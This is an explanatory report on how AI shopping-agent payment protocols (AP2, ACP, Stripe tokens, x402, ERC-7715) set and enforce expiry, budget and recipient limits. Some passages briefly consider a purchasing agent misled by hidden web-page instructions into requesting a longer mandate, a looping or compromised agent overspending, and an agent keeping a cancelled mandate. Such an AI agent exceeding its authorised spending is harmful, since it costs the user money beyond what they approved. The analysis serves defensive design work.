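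The team concludes from its analysis that a signed payment permission can respect a buyer's instructions only if it fixes who gets the money, caps the total and sets a period within which the transfer must happen. The complete checker rejected all 1,680 permissions in the full test set that allowed something the buyer had not approved. It accepted 300 of them without its time check, 360 without its recipient check and 434 without its amount check. The team generated these permissions from a list of faults it had chosen, so the numbers don't measure how often each fault occurs in practice. But each check caught faults that the other two missed.

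The time check must also apply to the transfer itself. In one common type of wallet permission, the deadline limits only when someone can submit the signed permission. Once submitted, the permission allows spending with no end date.

### Limits on time and limits on number

A count limit caps how many actions an agent can perform, however long it takes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, March 2026) makes the most detailed case for using one in place of an expiry date. Parakhin works at Okta, a company that manages logins and access rights, and writes mainly about agents that send requests to business software.

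Parakhin considers a credential that its issuer has revoked but that an agent can still use until it expires. The possible damage, measured in unauthorised requests, is the agent's request rate multiplied by the credential's time to live (TTL). In one minute, a person making one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000. Time limits that were tolerable for people may therefore be far too long for software.

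The proposed alternative is a credential that works for a fixed number of operations, n. After that the agent must ask the issuer for a new one, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent's access. After the revocation, the agent can perform at most n operations with each credential, however fast it works.

Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation that divides time into steps called ticks. The first gave credentials a time limit (TTL), and the second gave them an operation limit. In the third, the issuer announced revocations immediately, and in the fourth, the agent checked for them at intervals. Each method was run ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 120 runs.

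| Scenario | Speed | TTL | Operation limit | Average unauthorised operations with the TTL | Average with the operation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agents | 10 agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in a tick | 120 ticks | 60 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Customer records | 1 agent, 100 operations a tick | 60 ticks | 50 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Sudden burst | 5 agents, 12 operations a tick during the burst | 3,000 ticks | 100 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

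The paper highlights a 120-fold reduction for customer records and a 184-fold reduction for the burst. Both figures depend heavily on the settings. In the customer-records scenario, the issuer revokes access at the very start, so the TTL necessarily results in 100 × 60 = 6,000 unauthorised operations and the count limit in 50. A count limit of 500 would have made the reduction 12-fold. In the burst scenario, each run lasted 300 ticks and the TTL was 3,000, so no credential expired before the run ended, and the 184-fold figure in effect compares a count limit with no time limit.

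In the payment scenario, the closest to shopping, the count limit did slightly worse on average than the TTL and varied much more between runs. Immediate announcement did best, with 14.9 unauthorised operations. Parakhin attributes the small differences between methods to the agents' low speed.

Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about 10 operations a second should not hold credentials limited by time. The simulation doesn't establish that threshold, because none of the scenarios tests speeds on either side of it and a tick has no fixed length in seconds. It is still a reasonable rule of thumb, because at high speeds even a very short TTL allows many operations.

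### How far the simulation applies to shopping

The agent stuck on the $20 order makes one purchase every 30 seconds, which is 300 times slower than Parakhin's threshold. At that speed, a time limit can be stricter than a count limit. This happens when the time limit T is shorter than N/r, the time an agent working at rate r needs to reach the count limit N. An agent that performs 100 operations a second reaches a limit of 50 in half a second, and hardly any practical time limit is shorter than that. The shopping agent needs 25 minutes to place 50 orders, so a five-minute limit would stop it at $200, while a 50-order limit would let it spend $1,000. The agent that orders infant formula monthly would need more than four years to place 50 orders.

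Few shoppers would set a limit of 50. Someone who wants one pair of shoes can allow one purchase, and the agent never needs a renewal, so count limits suit shopping better than the simulation suggests. Parakhin's agents perform a continuous stream of operations, so they must renew constantly under a low limit. Parakhin estimates that 2% of operations need a renewal check with a limit of 50, and 10% with a limit of 10.

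The simulation also counts damage only after someone revokes the credential. Until then, an agent that reaches its limit receives another batch of operations. Five-minute tokens have the same gap. A shopper's limit of five orders caps the loss only if the agent can't get five more without asking. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a similar failure in agents that repeat computing work. If two steps can send work back to each other, and each return restores the other's attempts, they can continue forever while both appear to be within their limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this with a single limit on returns for the whole run.

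The simulation gives every operation the same weight, and Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the most harmful ones available. The harm from a purchase depends largely on its price. Five $2,000 sofas cost over four times what the $20 loop can spend in an hour.

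## How the Agent Payments Protocol writes and checks expiry

An expiry date can stop a purchase only if the agent cannot alter it and someone else checks it against the current time before payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the fullest public specification for doing this in unattended purchases. It sets out who writes the date, who signs it and who should check it, but leaves several of the safeguards optional.

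### From version 0.1 to version 0.2

Version 0.1 of AP2, from September 2025, has a record called the Intent Mandate for purchases made while the user is absent. It can include the payment methods the agent may charge, the criteria for the purchase, the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language, and a time to live (TTL). The specification defines the TTL as an expiration time, so it is unclear whether the field holds a duration or an end date. The TTL is also optional, because the specification says only that an Intent Mandate "may contain" these items.

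The Intent Mandate was mostly a plan. Google's roadmap left unattended purchases to later versions, and the code samples for version 0.1 cover only attended purchases and include creation times but no expiry dates. The agent's freedom also depended partly on how the merchant interpreted the user's request. In one scenario, a user asks for two tickets to a Las Vegas concert, close to the stage, for at most $1,000. The merchant finds three kinds of seat that fit and can either call the user back to choose or sell the cheapest.

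The designers had already identified the risk that a wallet might create a payment token long before the purchase, giving someone a chance to misuse it in between.

Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. The new version added unattended purchases, and Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Open and closed mandates replaced the Intent Mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. The user's conditions are now separate rules that conventional software can test, and each mandate can carry an exact end time.

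Version 0.2 is a contribution to a future standard and may still change. According to FIDO Alliance (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and further develop it. The same group has received Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines what the user has authorised, and Verifiable Intent lets banks and merchants prove it afterwards. AP2's documentation still described version 0.2 in late August 2026, and no newer version appears to have followed.

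### Who writes, signs and checks a mandate

The shoe purchase from 1 November involves four mandates: an open and a closed one for the goods, and the same for the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work as follows.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Purchasing agent | Writes the contents of both open mandates, including any expiry date |
| Display | Trusted surface | Shows the contents to the user and obtains consent |
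| Sign | Trusted surface | Creates the signed open mandates and hands them to the agent |
| Close | Purchasing agent | Signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for one basket |
| Check the payment | Credential provider and, if involved, the card network | Verify the open and closed payment mandates before releasing a payment token |
| Check the goods | Merchant | Verifies the open and closed checkout mandates before completing the order |
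| Check the token | Merchant's payment processor | Verifies that the token belongs to this checkout |

The agent proposes the end date of its own authority. If hidden instructions on a web page mislead it before the user approves the mandate, it could request a year for an errand that needs a week. The trusted surface has to display the mandate's contents, but AP2 doesn't specify how prominently the date should appear. One example in AP2 includes approval-screen text for a $150 rabbit that the user buys in person, listing the animal, the quantity and the price. AP2 has no equivalent example for an unattended purchase, where the user would also need to see how long the permission lasts.

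Once the trusted surface has signed a mandate, the agent can't change its expiry date without invalidating the signature. The signing key may belong to the user or to the company that supplies the agent. If the key belongs to the company, AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing it. Otherwise the agent could issue itself a new mandate whenever the old one expired.

Suppose the price stays high all November and falls at 9:02 on 1 December, two minutes after the permission ends. The agent can still fill a basket and obtain a signed checkout from the merchant, because nobody has checked the mandates yet. It can also sign the closed mandates with its own key. The credential provider should then see that the open payment mandate has expired and refuse to release a token. If it misses this, the merchant should catch the expired checkout mandate. If the merchant also misses it,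 the payment processor can still catch the expiry if the token contains the payment mandates, as it does in AP2's example of this flow.

These checks aren't always independent, because one company can fill several roles and a merchant can delegate its check to its payment processor. They also happen at different times. A token that the agent obtained at 8:58 may still work at 9:01, but a merchant that checks the expired checkout mandate will refuse the order. The two open mandates could have different end times, since AP2 doesn't require them to match. If every party checks, the agent's authority to buy ends at the earlier time.

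It is unclear whether every verifier will check the expiry date. Under AP2, every verifier must process the chain of signed records, confirm that the closed mandate doesn't change anything the open mandate fixed, and test each constraint. AP2's description of these tasks doesn't mention the expiry date. The check would fit naturally into the first task, but AP2 refers implementers to Delegate SD-JWT, a separate draft by an individual contributor, for the details.

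AP2 also has no error code for an expired mandate. The closest is `invalid_credential`, which covers any mandate that fails verification and which AP2 treats as final. In contrast, `unresolved_constraint`, the code for a condition that a verifier can't confirm, can prompt the agent to ask the user to approve the finished basket. A well-built agent would check when its mandate expires and ask for re-approval in time. An agent that waited for the error could not tell an expired mandate from a forged one unless the verifier explained the cause in the optional description field.

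When a purchase is disputed, AP2 requires the examiner to verify the checkout mandate again under the merchant's rules. By then, perhaps weeks later, a short-lived mandate will have expired, so checking it against the current date would reject a purchase that was valid when the agent made it. Every receipt must include its creation time, which the examiner could sensibly use instead, but the specification doesn't mention this option.

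### The fields and the limits

A mandate records its creation time in `iat`, short for "issued at", and its end time in `exp`. Both count seconds from the start of 1970 in universal time, so a shop in Tokyo and a wallet company in Dublin read the same moment from the same number. Subtracting `iat` from `exp` gives the TTL, which is 2,592,000 seconds for the 30-day shoe permission.

A third field, `cnf`, holds the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key. The agent has that private key and can keep signing purchases as long as the mandate is valid, so the user relies on the expiry date and the other limits for protection against the agent itself.

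AP2 lets an agent hide parts of a mandate that a recipient doesn't need, such as the names of other permitted shops. The checkout mandate's schema doesn't allow this for `exp`, so an agent can't hide the end date when it presents that mandate.

The user's other conditions are called constraints. Four of them limit money or time.

| Constraint | What it limits | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
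| `amount_range` | The smallest and largest amount of a single payment, in one currency | The payment amount |
| `budget` | The total of all payments under the mandate | The payment amount and a record of earlier spending |
| `agent_recurrence` | How often the agent may reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times | The time of the last use and a count of uses |
| `execution_date` | The earliest and latest date for the payment itself | The payment date |

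The upper end of `amount_range` caps each purchase, and `budget` caps total spending. AP2 has no constraint for a periodic allowance. A parent who wants to allow $60 a month for children's shoes could combine a $60 cap with monthly recurrence, but this would permit only one purchase a month. After buying a $25 pair of sandals, the agent could not buy anything else until the next month, leaving $35 unspent.

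Recurrence has seven settings, from `ON_DEMAND` through daily, weekly and longer intervals to annual. For the fixed intervals, the verifier measures the time since the agent last presented the mandate. The wording doesn't exclude failed attempts, so if a shop rejects January's monthly order of infant formula because the formula is out of stock, a verifier that follows the text literally could refuse another attempt until February.

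An `execution_date` window can back up `exp`. If the shoe mandate has no `exp` but allows payment only until 30 November, a verifier should reject a payment on 5 December. When the closed mandate has no payment date, this works only if the verifier compares the window with the current time.

### A $199 purchase, field by field

AP2 includes a complete example, the purchase of a pair of gold "SuperShoe" trainers in a women's size 9. The open payment mandate contains the following.

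| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `vct` | `mandate.payment.open.1` | An open payment mandate, first version of the format |
| `amount_range` | 0 to 20000, USD | Up to $200, in cents |
| `allowed_payees` | Demo Merchant | The agent may pay only this shop |
| `payment.reference` | A digital fingerprint | Ties the mandate to the matching open checkout mandate |
| `cnf` | A public key | Identifies the agent that may use the mandate |
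| `iat` | 1777342357 | 02:12:37 universal time on 28 April 2026 |
| `exp` | 1777345957 | 03:12:37 the same day, 3,600 seconds later |

Thirteen seconds after the creation time, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199 to Demo Merchant on a card ending in 4242. The amount is $1 below the cap, the shop is the permitted one, and the permission has almost an hour left. Six seconds later, the agent signs the closed checkout mandate. Neither closed mandate has its own expiry date, so the deadline has to come from the open mandates.

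The example contains no `budget` or `agent_recurrence` constraint because it covers a single purchase. If the agent makes only one purchase, the user can't lose more than $200 however long the permission lasts, and the one-hour expiry limits how long that money is at risk.

Each signed record has an outer layer and, inside it, the mandate's contents. In this example the expiry dates (`exp`) are only in the contents, so a program that checks only the outer layer for an expiry date would find none to enforce.

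A program checking a mandate's expiry might also read the wrong date. In the rabbit example, the outer layer is the user's digital payment card, which has its own `exp` date in September 2029. If the program applied that date to a mandate signed in April 2026, it would accept the mandate for more than three years. Any software that verifies mandates therefore needs a test with a valid card and an expired mandate.

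### One hour and a falling price

The sample mandate lasts an hour, but AP2's standard scenario is to buy shoes when the price drops below $100. If the user had approved a mandate at 9 a.m. on 1 November, it would have expired at 10 a.m., but the price did not fall until 12 November. The user would have had to approve more than 250 one-hour mandates to cover the wait, including several every night.

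The one-hour limit is only an illustration. AP2 recommends setting `exp` to "the smallest value that will allow the Shopping Agent to complete the assigned task", which could well be a month if the agent is waiting for a price drop. The example agent put the shoes in its basket within seconds, so an hour was far more than it needed. A second sample mandate in the documentation also lasts exactly 3,600 seconds.

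A one-hour expiry could work for the tickets in Google's example if the user knows when they go on sale and approves the mandate shortly before then. It would be useless for the concert tickets in the specification, because the agent should buy them "as soon as they become available" and no date is given.

Developers may copy the sample's time limit into real products, as often happens with sample code, and those who test only quick purchases would have no reason to change it. Their users' agents would then work well for immediate orders but stop without notice on the errands that most need an unattended agent. A sample with a longer limit, written for an agent that waits, would make the recommendation easier to follow.

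### Safeguards that AP2 leaves optional

Both mandate schemas mark `exp` as not required, so a mandate without an end date is valid. Choosing the smallest workable value is "RECOMMENDED", which in specifications of this kind means advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason, rather than a requirement, so a product can issue mandates that last ten years and still follow AP2.

The designers don't explain why `exp` is optional. This makes sense for a closed mandate in an attended purchase, because the user approves one basket and the payment follows moments later. But an open mandate may go unused for weeks with nobody watching. AP2 already requires `cnf`, the field for the agent's key, in open mandates, though it is optional in general. One more sentence in the specification would make `exp` compulsory in open mandates too, without changing attended purchases.

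FIDO's working group could require an expiry date without causing older software to misread mandates. Each mandate states its format version, as in `mandate.payment.open.1`, and verifiers have to match the whole name exactly. A later version ending in `.2` could require the date, and the name would show which rule applied.

AP2 is stricter about constraints than about expiry dates. A verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed, which blocks the purchase, but a missing expiry date lets the purchase through.

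The gap matters most for mandates that the agent can reuse. Suppose the agent that keeps a kitchen stocked with coffee has a mandate that caps each payment at $20 and allows reuse on demand. The app that created the mandate set no `budget`, maximum number of uses or `exp`. AP2 requires none of these, so the mandate is valid with no limit on total spending. An agent stuck in a loop could keep ordering until something outside the mandate stopped it.

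The monthly order of infant formula has the same flaw if its mandate has no end date or maximum number of uses. AP2's example of monthly recurrence sets a maximum of 12 uses, which would end the order after a year, but that field is optional too.

AP2 already lets any party in a transaction challenge it and bring the user back, so a wallet company acting as a credential provider could make this its policy for any reusable mandate that has neither a budget nor an end date.

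### Cents and dollars

AP2's examples still mix cents and dollars. The definition of `amount_range` calls for whole numbers of cents, and the $199 purchase follows it. But the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which are clearly in dollars. The maximum in `budget` can be any number, with no unit stated, and its example is 1000.00.

A developer who copied the wrong example could create a limit that is off by a factor of 100. If an app writes a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and the wallet company's software reads the number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. If the app writes 1000.00 in dollars and the software reads it as cents, the agent would have to stop at $10. The $10 limit would annoy users but cost them nothing, and somebody would probably report it the same day, while the $100,000 limit could go unnoticed until an agent malfunctioned.

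The merchant's checkout in the $199 example also gives the price as 199.0. This is less of a problem because AP2 leaves the checkout format to other standards, but software comparing the basket with the payment has to convert between the two formats.

### Limits that need a record

A verifier needs only the mandate and a reliable clock to check an expiry date. It should use its own clock, because the agent writes the creation time on each closed mandate and could backdate it. Budgets and recurrence limits are harder to check because the verifier also has to know what the agent has already bought.

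AP2 requires the verifier to add each approved amount to a running total, but it doesn't name one party to keep that total for everyone. Suppose the family's $250 shoe budget covers two cards in different wallets. The first wallet approves two pairs at $94 each and records $188. The second has no record of any purchases, so it also approves two pairs and records $188. The family has now spent $376, even though each wallet applied the budget correctly to the payments it had recorded.

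The agent could add up all four purchases, but AP2's designers regard it as a potential attacker, so its total can't be the only safeguard. A single wallet or card network could keep a reliable total if it handled every payment under the mandate. That would work for a mandate limited to one card, which is a reason to limit mandates to one card.

EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for agent payments, with comments invited until 30 September 2026. EMVCo notes in the draft that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared record that lasts from one transaction to the next. It proposes "Intent Services", where payment companies could register what a consumer had authorised, look it up and keep its status current. With such a service, two wallets could apply one budget. The service would have to respond quickly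 and stay available, because a wallet that couldn't reach it would have to either block a purchase that might be legitimate or approve it without checking the record.

Until then, `exp` is the more reliable limit for a mandate that several companies check separately. Both wallets would reject a payment after 1 December even if they exchanged no data.

### Why the designers want short mandates

The recommendation on expiry follows from the designers' view that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. They expect some agents to choose malicious products or make poor purchases, and they rely on checks by other parties to limit the damage. According to AP2, enforcing the constraints keeps the worst-case effects "strictly bounded". That is true of the $199 example, with its single shop and $200 cap, but not of the coffee mandate, which limits each order without limiting how many orders the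 agent can place.

The user signs an open mandate before anyone knows what the agent will buy, so the protocol ties the mandate to one agent through `cnf` and recommends the shortest workable expiry. An agent must also wait for a rejection before it tries again, to prevent two purchases on one approval. The text doesn't explain how this rule fits with `agent_recurrence`, which lets an agent use a mandate again after a successful purchase.

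For long-lasting mandates, AP2's designers advise makers of purchasing agents to let users manage active mandates and the tasks they belong to. They also want agents to notify users even when acting alone, and they describe limits on duration as important for keeping the user in control. A good version would be a page where our shopper sees "Running shoes, under $100, until 1 December" and can cancel it. The advice is a "SHOULD", so a product without such a page can still follow AP2.

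The agent's software keeps the list of active mandates, and AP2 defines no message to tell the credential provider or the merchant that the user has cancelled one. Software that works properly deletes the cancelled mandate, and the agent stops using it. But if the software is faulty or an attacker controls it, the agent may keep a copy and continue to present it, and the signature, key and constraints will all still pass the checks. The wallet company could block the card or the agent if the user contacted it directly. Otherwise, the mandate stays usable until the date in `exp`, if it has one.

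## Expiry in checkout tokens, card credentials and stablecoin payments

AP2 puts an end date on the user's instruction, while most card-based systems put one on the credential that pays for a single purchase. The credential's end date limits how long a shop or a thief can charge the card, but the agent can often get another credential. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Stablecoin payments are closer to AP2 because the user's wallet signs the authority to move money, and a program on a blockchain can enforce the dates on that authority.

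### The allowance in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which lets a shopper pay a merchant from inside a chat. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the payment step. After the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor, along with an "allowance" that restricts their use. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant to complete the order.

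The allowance has six required fields. For the $94 shoes, `max_amount` would be 9400 cents and `currency` would be US dollars. The `merchant_id` identifies the shop, and the `checkout_session_id` ties the payment to one checkout. The protocol accepts only `one_time` as the `reason`, and `expires_at` sets the end time. Every ACP payment token is therefore a single-use permission that expires. AP2 doesn't guarantee this for its mandates.

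But the allowance can't cover the wait for a lower price. A checkout session exists only once the agent has started a purchase, so on 1 November OpenAI would have no session to put in the field. The token can pay for the shoes on 12 November, but permission to wait until then has to come from elsewhere. In AP2's terms, the allowance resembles a closed mandate.

Neither OpenAI's specification nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol's own reference gives a default token lifetime. The protocol's *Delegate payment*, in the version dated 30 January 2026, has three sample expiry times. One is the last second of 2025, a month before the version's date. The others are noon on 13 February and 18:30 on 15 February 2026. Measured from a sample token's creation time of 14:30 on 12 February, these would give lifetimes of about 21 hours and three days, but the samples don't describe a single transaction, so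 the gaps don't show how long a token should last. A processor can reject an invalid expiry date, though the reference sets no maximum.

ACP also has a partial defence against retry loops. The sender can label a token request, and if the same request arrives again with the same label, the processor doesn't create a second token. The label is optional in the protocol's reference, and it protects only the token creation step. An agent that mistakes a successful order for a failure and begins a new checkout gets a new session, token and expiry time. In Instant Checkout, the buyer would have noticed the second checkout, because buyers confirmed the shipping details and paid for each order themselves.

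### What remained after Instant Checkout

When OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026, it kept ACP but changed the protocol's main use. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded it so that merchants could feed product catalogues and promotions into ChatGPT. Walmart brought its own payment system to its new ChatGPT app. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* reports that Walmart executive Daniel Danker had found conversion rates three times lower for products sold directly in the chat than for those that sent shoppers to Walmart's site. Customers feared that items bought one at a time would arrive in separate boxes.

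Payment companies still document the payment half of the protocol. Adyen lists the same six allowance fields, and Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page still included a sample single-use allowance in August 2026. This is evidence that processors support the format, but it doesn't show whether many shoppers pay with it.

Stripe's version of the token has spread beyond ChatGPT. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that Affirm and Klarna, which let shoppers pay over time, were using it.

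### Stripe's shared payment tokens

A shared payment token lets a seller charge a stored payment method without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* says "the agent" creates the token and sets its limits. In practice, "the agent" is the company that runs the AI agent, because the payment method is stored in that company's Stripe account.

Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* requires the issuer to specify the payment method, seller, currency and maximum amount. The expiry date is optional, and the document gives no default. OpenAI describes Stripe's token as the first one compatible with its own specification, but that specification makes the expiry date compulsory. A developer who works only from Stripe's document may therefore leave out a date that OpenAI requires.

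The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows spending of up to $10 and expires 24 hours after it is created. Meow's software creates Stripe tokens from its customers' cards, and the sample request in its *Create Payment Token* sets a 60-minute expiry. Both time limits are examples, and neither company recommends them.

It is less clear whether a seller can use a token more than once. Stripe keeps a running total of charges, and the token ends when that total reaches the maximum. This suggests that the maximum is a total budget, so a seller that charges $4 to a $10 token could later charge another $6. But Stripe also tells agents to match the maximum to the price of the transaction, in which case one full payment uses up the token. A token can also end because it expires, the issuer revokes it or the seller marks it as resolved.

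Stripe may be developing a renewable version of the token. Its *Class* reference for an alpha release of its Ruby library includes a `recurring_interval` field, which sets how often the amount limit resets. The public instructions for creating a token don't include this field. If Stripe adds it and leaves the expiry date optional, a developer could create a recurring allowance with no limit on total spending.

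These limits restrict the seller much more than the agent, because the agent's company still holds the payment method and can create a new token with a new date. A user who wants the agent to stop shopping on 1 December needs the company to enforce that date before it creates each token. The token doesn't carry the user's signed instruction, so Stripe can't check the new request against that instruction.

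The seller may also have other ways to charge the customer. The issuer can allow the seller to save the underlying payment method and reuse it when the customer is present at checkout. Lago's *Shared Payment Tokens* describes how Lago's billing software charges a token automatically when it generates an invoice. If the customer already has a card saved with the seller, Lago charges that card and ignores the token. The customer could then see a $50 limit and a Friday expiry on the token while the software charges a saved card to which neither applies.

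Stripe notifies the agent when a seller uses a token, so an agent that never received the seller's reply can still learn that the payment went through. This can prevent some duplicate orders if the agent reads the notice before it tries again.

### Card credentials and retailers' controls

ChatGPT Wallet uses tokens from the card networks. After the user approves a basket, the network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* describes the token as single-use. Neither The Paypers nor Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports how long the token lasts.

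The expiry date on a substitute card is probably a poor guide to how long an agent can spend. The tokens work with existing checkout pages, which generally ask for a month and a year. ACP also records a card's expiry by month and year, separately from the exact end time of the allowance. One of its samples combines a card valid until November 2026 with an allowance that ends at noon on 13 February. A shop can't enforce a fifteen-minute limit using only a month and year, although the network could apply a shorter limit in its own systems. The single-use rule protects the user more, since a second charge should fail even on the same day.

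Business Today also reports that wallet users can set spending limits and authorise recurring purchases, but The Paypers describes such delegation as a planned feature. Until that feature is available, the wallet has no lasting permission that could expire.

Mastercard's system for agents, Agent Pay, also uses substitute credentials. Zhang and colleagues note that the network processes each payment as a separate authorisation, which they consider too cumbersome for agents that make many tiny payments. For a shopper buying one pair of shoes, the extra step is useful because the bank can refuse any payment. It can therefore block a cancelled credential at the next purchase, even if the credential's expiry date is years away.

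Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses how an agent proves its identity to a shop. A shop can know which agent it is dealing with without knowing whether the user's permission has ended.

The controls that Visa, Mastercard and Walmart have announced for unattended purchases mostly limit how much an agent can spend and at which shops. A customer can delete a Walmart Agent Profile, but unless Walmart adds an end date, one set up for Christmas presents and then forgotten could still allow purchases the following summer. With a $100 limit, the agent could spend at most $100 if the limit covers all its purchases together, but far more if it applies to each purchase.

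### Stablecoin transfers with a start and an end

x402 is a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It takes its name from a web status code, 402, that means "payment required". An agent asks a website for something, and the site replies with the amount, the stablecoin it accepts and the address to pay. The agent returns a signed payment. A service called a facilitator then checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain on the merchant's behalf.

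One common way to sign such a payment is ERC-3009, a proposed standard that the dollar stablecoin USDC supports. The signature fixes the amount, the recipient and two times, `validAfter` and `validBefore` (You et al.). The transfer can happen only after the first time and before the second. If these are 9:00:00 on 1 November and 9:00:00 on 1 December, the first valid second is 9:00:01 on 1 November and the last is 8:59:59 on 1 December. Each authorisation also has a unique number, so nobody can use it twice.

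The stablecoin's contract, the program that records who owns each coin, checks these times as it makes the transfer. A shop can't skip the check, and a payment that arrives too late fails even if every company involved has overlooked the date. AP2, by contrast, relies on wallets and merchants to check.

However, the contract can enforce only the date somebody signed, which may not be the date the user wanted. The x402 facilitator compares a payment's deadline with the current time, but it doesn't receive the user's instructions. To test its checks, You and colleagues ran them on 780 authorisations that each allowed something the buyer hadn't approved. When the merchant's payment request was honest, the checks accepted 120, of which 90 had a later deadline than the buyer had set. When the merchant could write the request to match the faulty payment, the checks accepted 690.

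The authorisation's start time needs a check too. If a shopper wants no charge before payday on 25 November, a correct deadline does not prevent one when the authorisation becomes valid on 1 November. In the same study, a check that compared the displayed payee, amount and deadline with the buyer's instructions accepted all 90 authorisations that started too early.

Single-use authorisations can still produce a duplicate payment. If an agent signs a $25 payment, gets no response and signs another, the merchant can collect $50 because each signature is valid once. Researchers generated 30 such pairs, and all of them passed a check of the individual fields. The agent can retry safely by waiting until the first authorisation expires, confirming on the blockchain that nobody used it, and then signing again. The delay is tolerable if the first authorisation lasts five minutes, but impractical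 if it lasts a month.

Other signed payments have weaker limits. In an x402 scheme called `upto`, the user signs a maximum and a named facilitator can collect any amount up to it. If a software error makes that maximum a trillion times too large, the facilitator can take the user's whole balance, whereas an exact payment with the same error would fail because the user doesn't have the money.

An ordinary blockchain transfer has no expiry. If a wallet signs one and hands it to an agent, the agent can submit it months later, unless the account has already used that transfer's transaction number for another transaction. You et al. therefore advise wallets to refuse ordinary transfers when the user has set a deadline.

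They also trace the use of an EIP-2612 permit, a wallet permission whose deadline limits only when it can be submitted. In one test, a buyer allowed a payment of up to 285.09 USDC within about 46 hours, and the permit's deadline was about 31 hours after signing. The shop's address, the amount and the deadline all looked right. The attacker submitted the permit immediately, waited, and moved the full 285.09 USDC to its own address almost 32 days after the signing, 30 days after the buyer's instructions had expired.

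### Wallet permissions under ERC-7715

Agents that make several payments need a more flexible form of approval than one signature per transfer. ERC-7715, a draft standard, lets an app ask a user's wallet for permission in advance. In the system examined by You et al., the result is a delegation, a signed record that lets another party act through the user's account.

Such a delegation starts with unlimited authority. Each condition attached to it limits that authority, for example by capping the amount, setting an end time or allowing only certain actions. Separate programs on the blockchain check these conditions before and after every action and can cancel the action. If the wallet attaches no time condition, the delegation has no end date.

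The programs that enforce spending limits also record earlier payments. If every payment uses the same delegation, this solves the problem of the family whose two wallets each approved $188 against a $250 shoe budget. The program would check the second pair of purchases against the same running total and refuse any payment that took the total above $250. A periodic allowance still renews, so the total it permits depends on its end date.

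### Why a permission needs three limits together

In November 2026, You and colleagues found that a permission must limit the recipient, the total and the time. They reached this finding by considering everything that anyone holding the permission could do, including a dishonest agent, merchant or facilitator. Their example is a permission to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte, for at most $25 by Friday.

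If any one of the three limits is missing, the other two can't prevent some unwanted payments. Without a fixed recipient, a thief can send the $25 to their own address on Thursday, within the cap and before the end date. Without a cap, a faulty agent can empty the account before Saturday by paying Bean & Byte repeatedly. Without an end date, Bean & Byte can collect the $25 two years later, when the user has forgotten the subscription.

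To fix the recipient, an ERC-7715 permission has to restrict the agent to direct transfers as well as name the recipient's address. If a condition only requires every action to name Bean & Byte's address, the agent could still approve a spending allowance for that address. Whoever controls the shop's key could then use the allowance to send money anywhere.

The proof assumes that the user doesn't trust the merchant to choose where the money goes, though some users might, since they have agreed to pay the merchant. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, some permissions that let the merchant choose the destination became acceptable. Ordinary token allowances and EIP-2612 permits still failed because the allowance never expires, so the case for an end date holds even if the user trusts the merchant to choose the destination.

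The researchers wrote both their checking program and most of the attacks they used to test it, so the attacks could miss the same flaws as the program. To look for such flaws, they ran a tool that generates its own sequences of actions. It found a forbidden transfer for 49 of the 56 faulty permissions in its sample, and none for any permission the checker had accepted. The researchers also added the checker to the x402 client software and ran purchases on a local test blockchain. In one test, a payment of 25 USDC to the approved shop went through. The checker then blocked payments of 25 USDC to a different recipient and 26 USDC to the approved shop, although the buyer had 75 USDC left and the client's own limit was 40 USDC.

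The three limits are easiest to set when the user already knows the shop. If the agent is looking for the cheapest shoes anywhere, the recipient isn't known in advance. The user can list several acceptable shops or approve the recipient once the agent has found one, but with approval the purchase is no longer fully unattended. The limits also don't specify the goods, so the agent can still pay Bean & Byte $25 for the wrong coffee.

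### The limits side by side

The times in the table come from sample code or tests. None is a default.

| What expires | Who sets the time | Who enforces it | Example value | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 open mandate | The agent proposes it and the user approves | Wallet company, card network and merchant, if they check | 1 hour; the date is optional | Per-purchase cap, total budget or both, if set |
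| ACP payment token | OpenAI, in the allowance | Merchant's payment processor | Sample dates only; the date is compulsory | Maximum for one checkout at one merchant |
| Stripe shared payment token | The company that runs the agent | Stripe | 24 hours at Stripe, 60 minutes at Meow; the date is optional | Maximum total for one seller |
| ChatGPT Wallet card token | Card network | Card network and bank | Lifetime not reported | One approved purchase |
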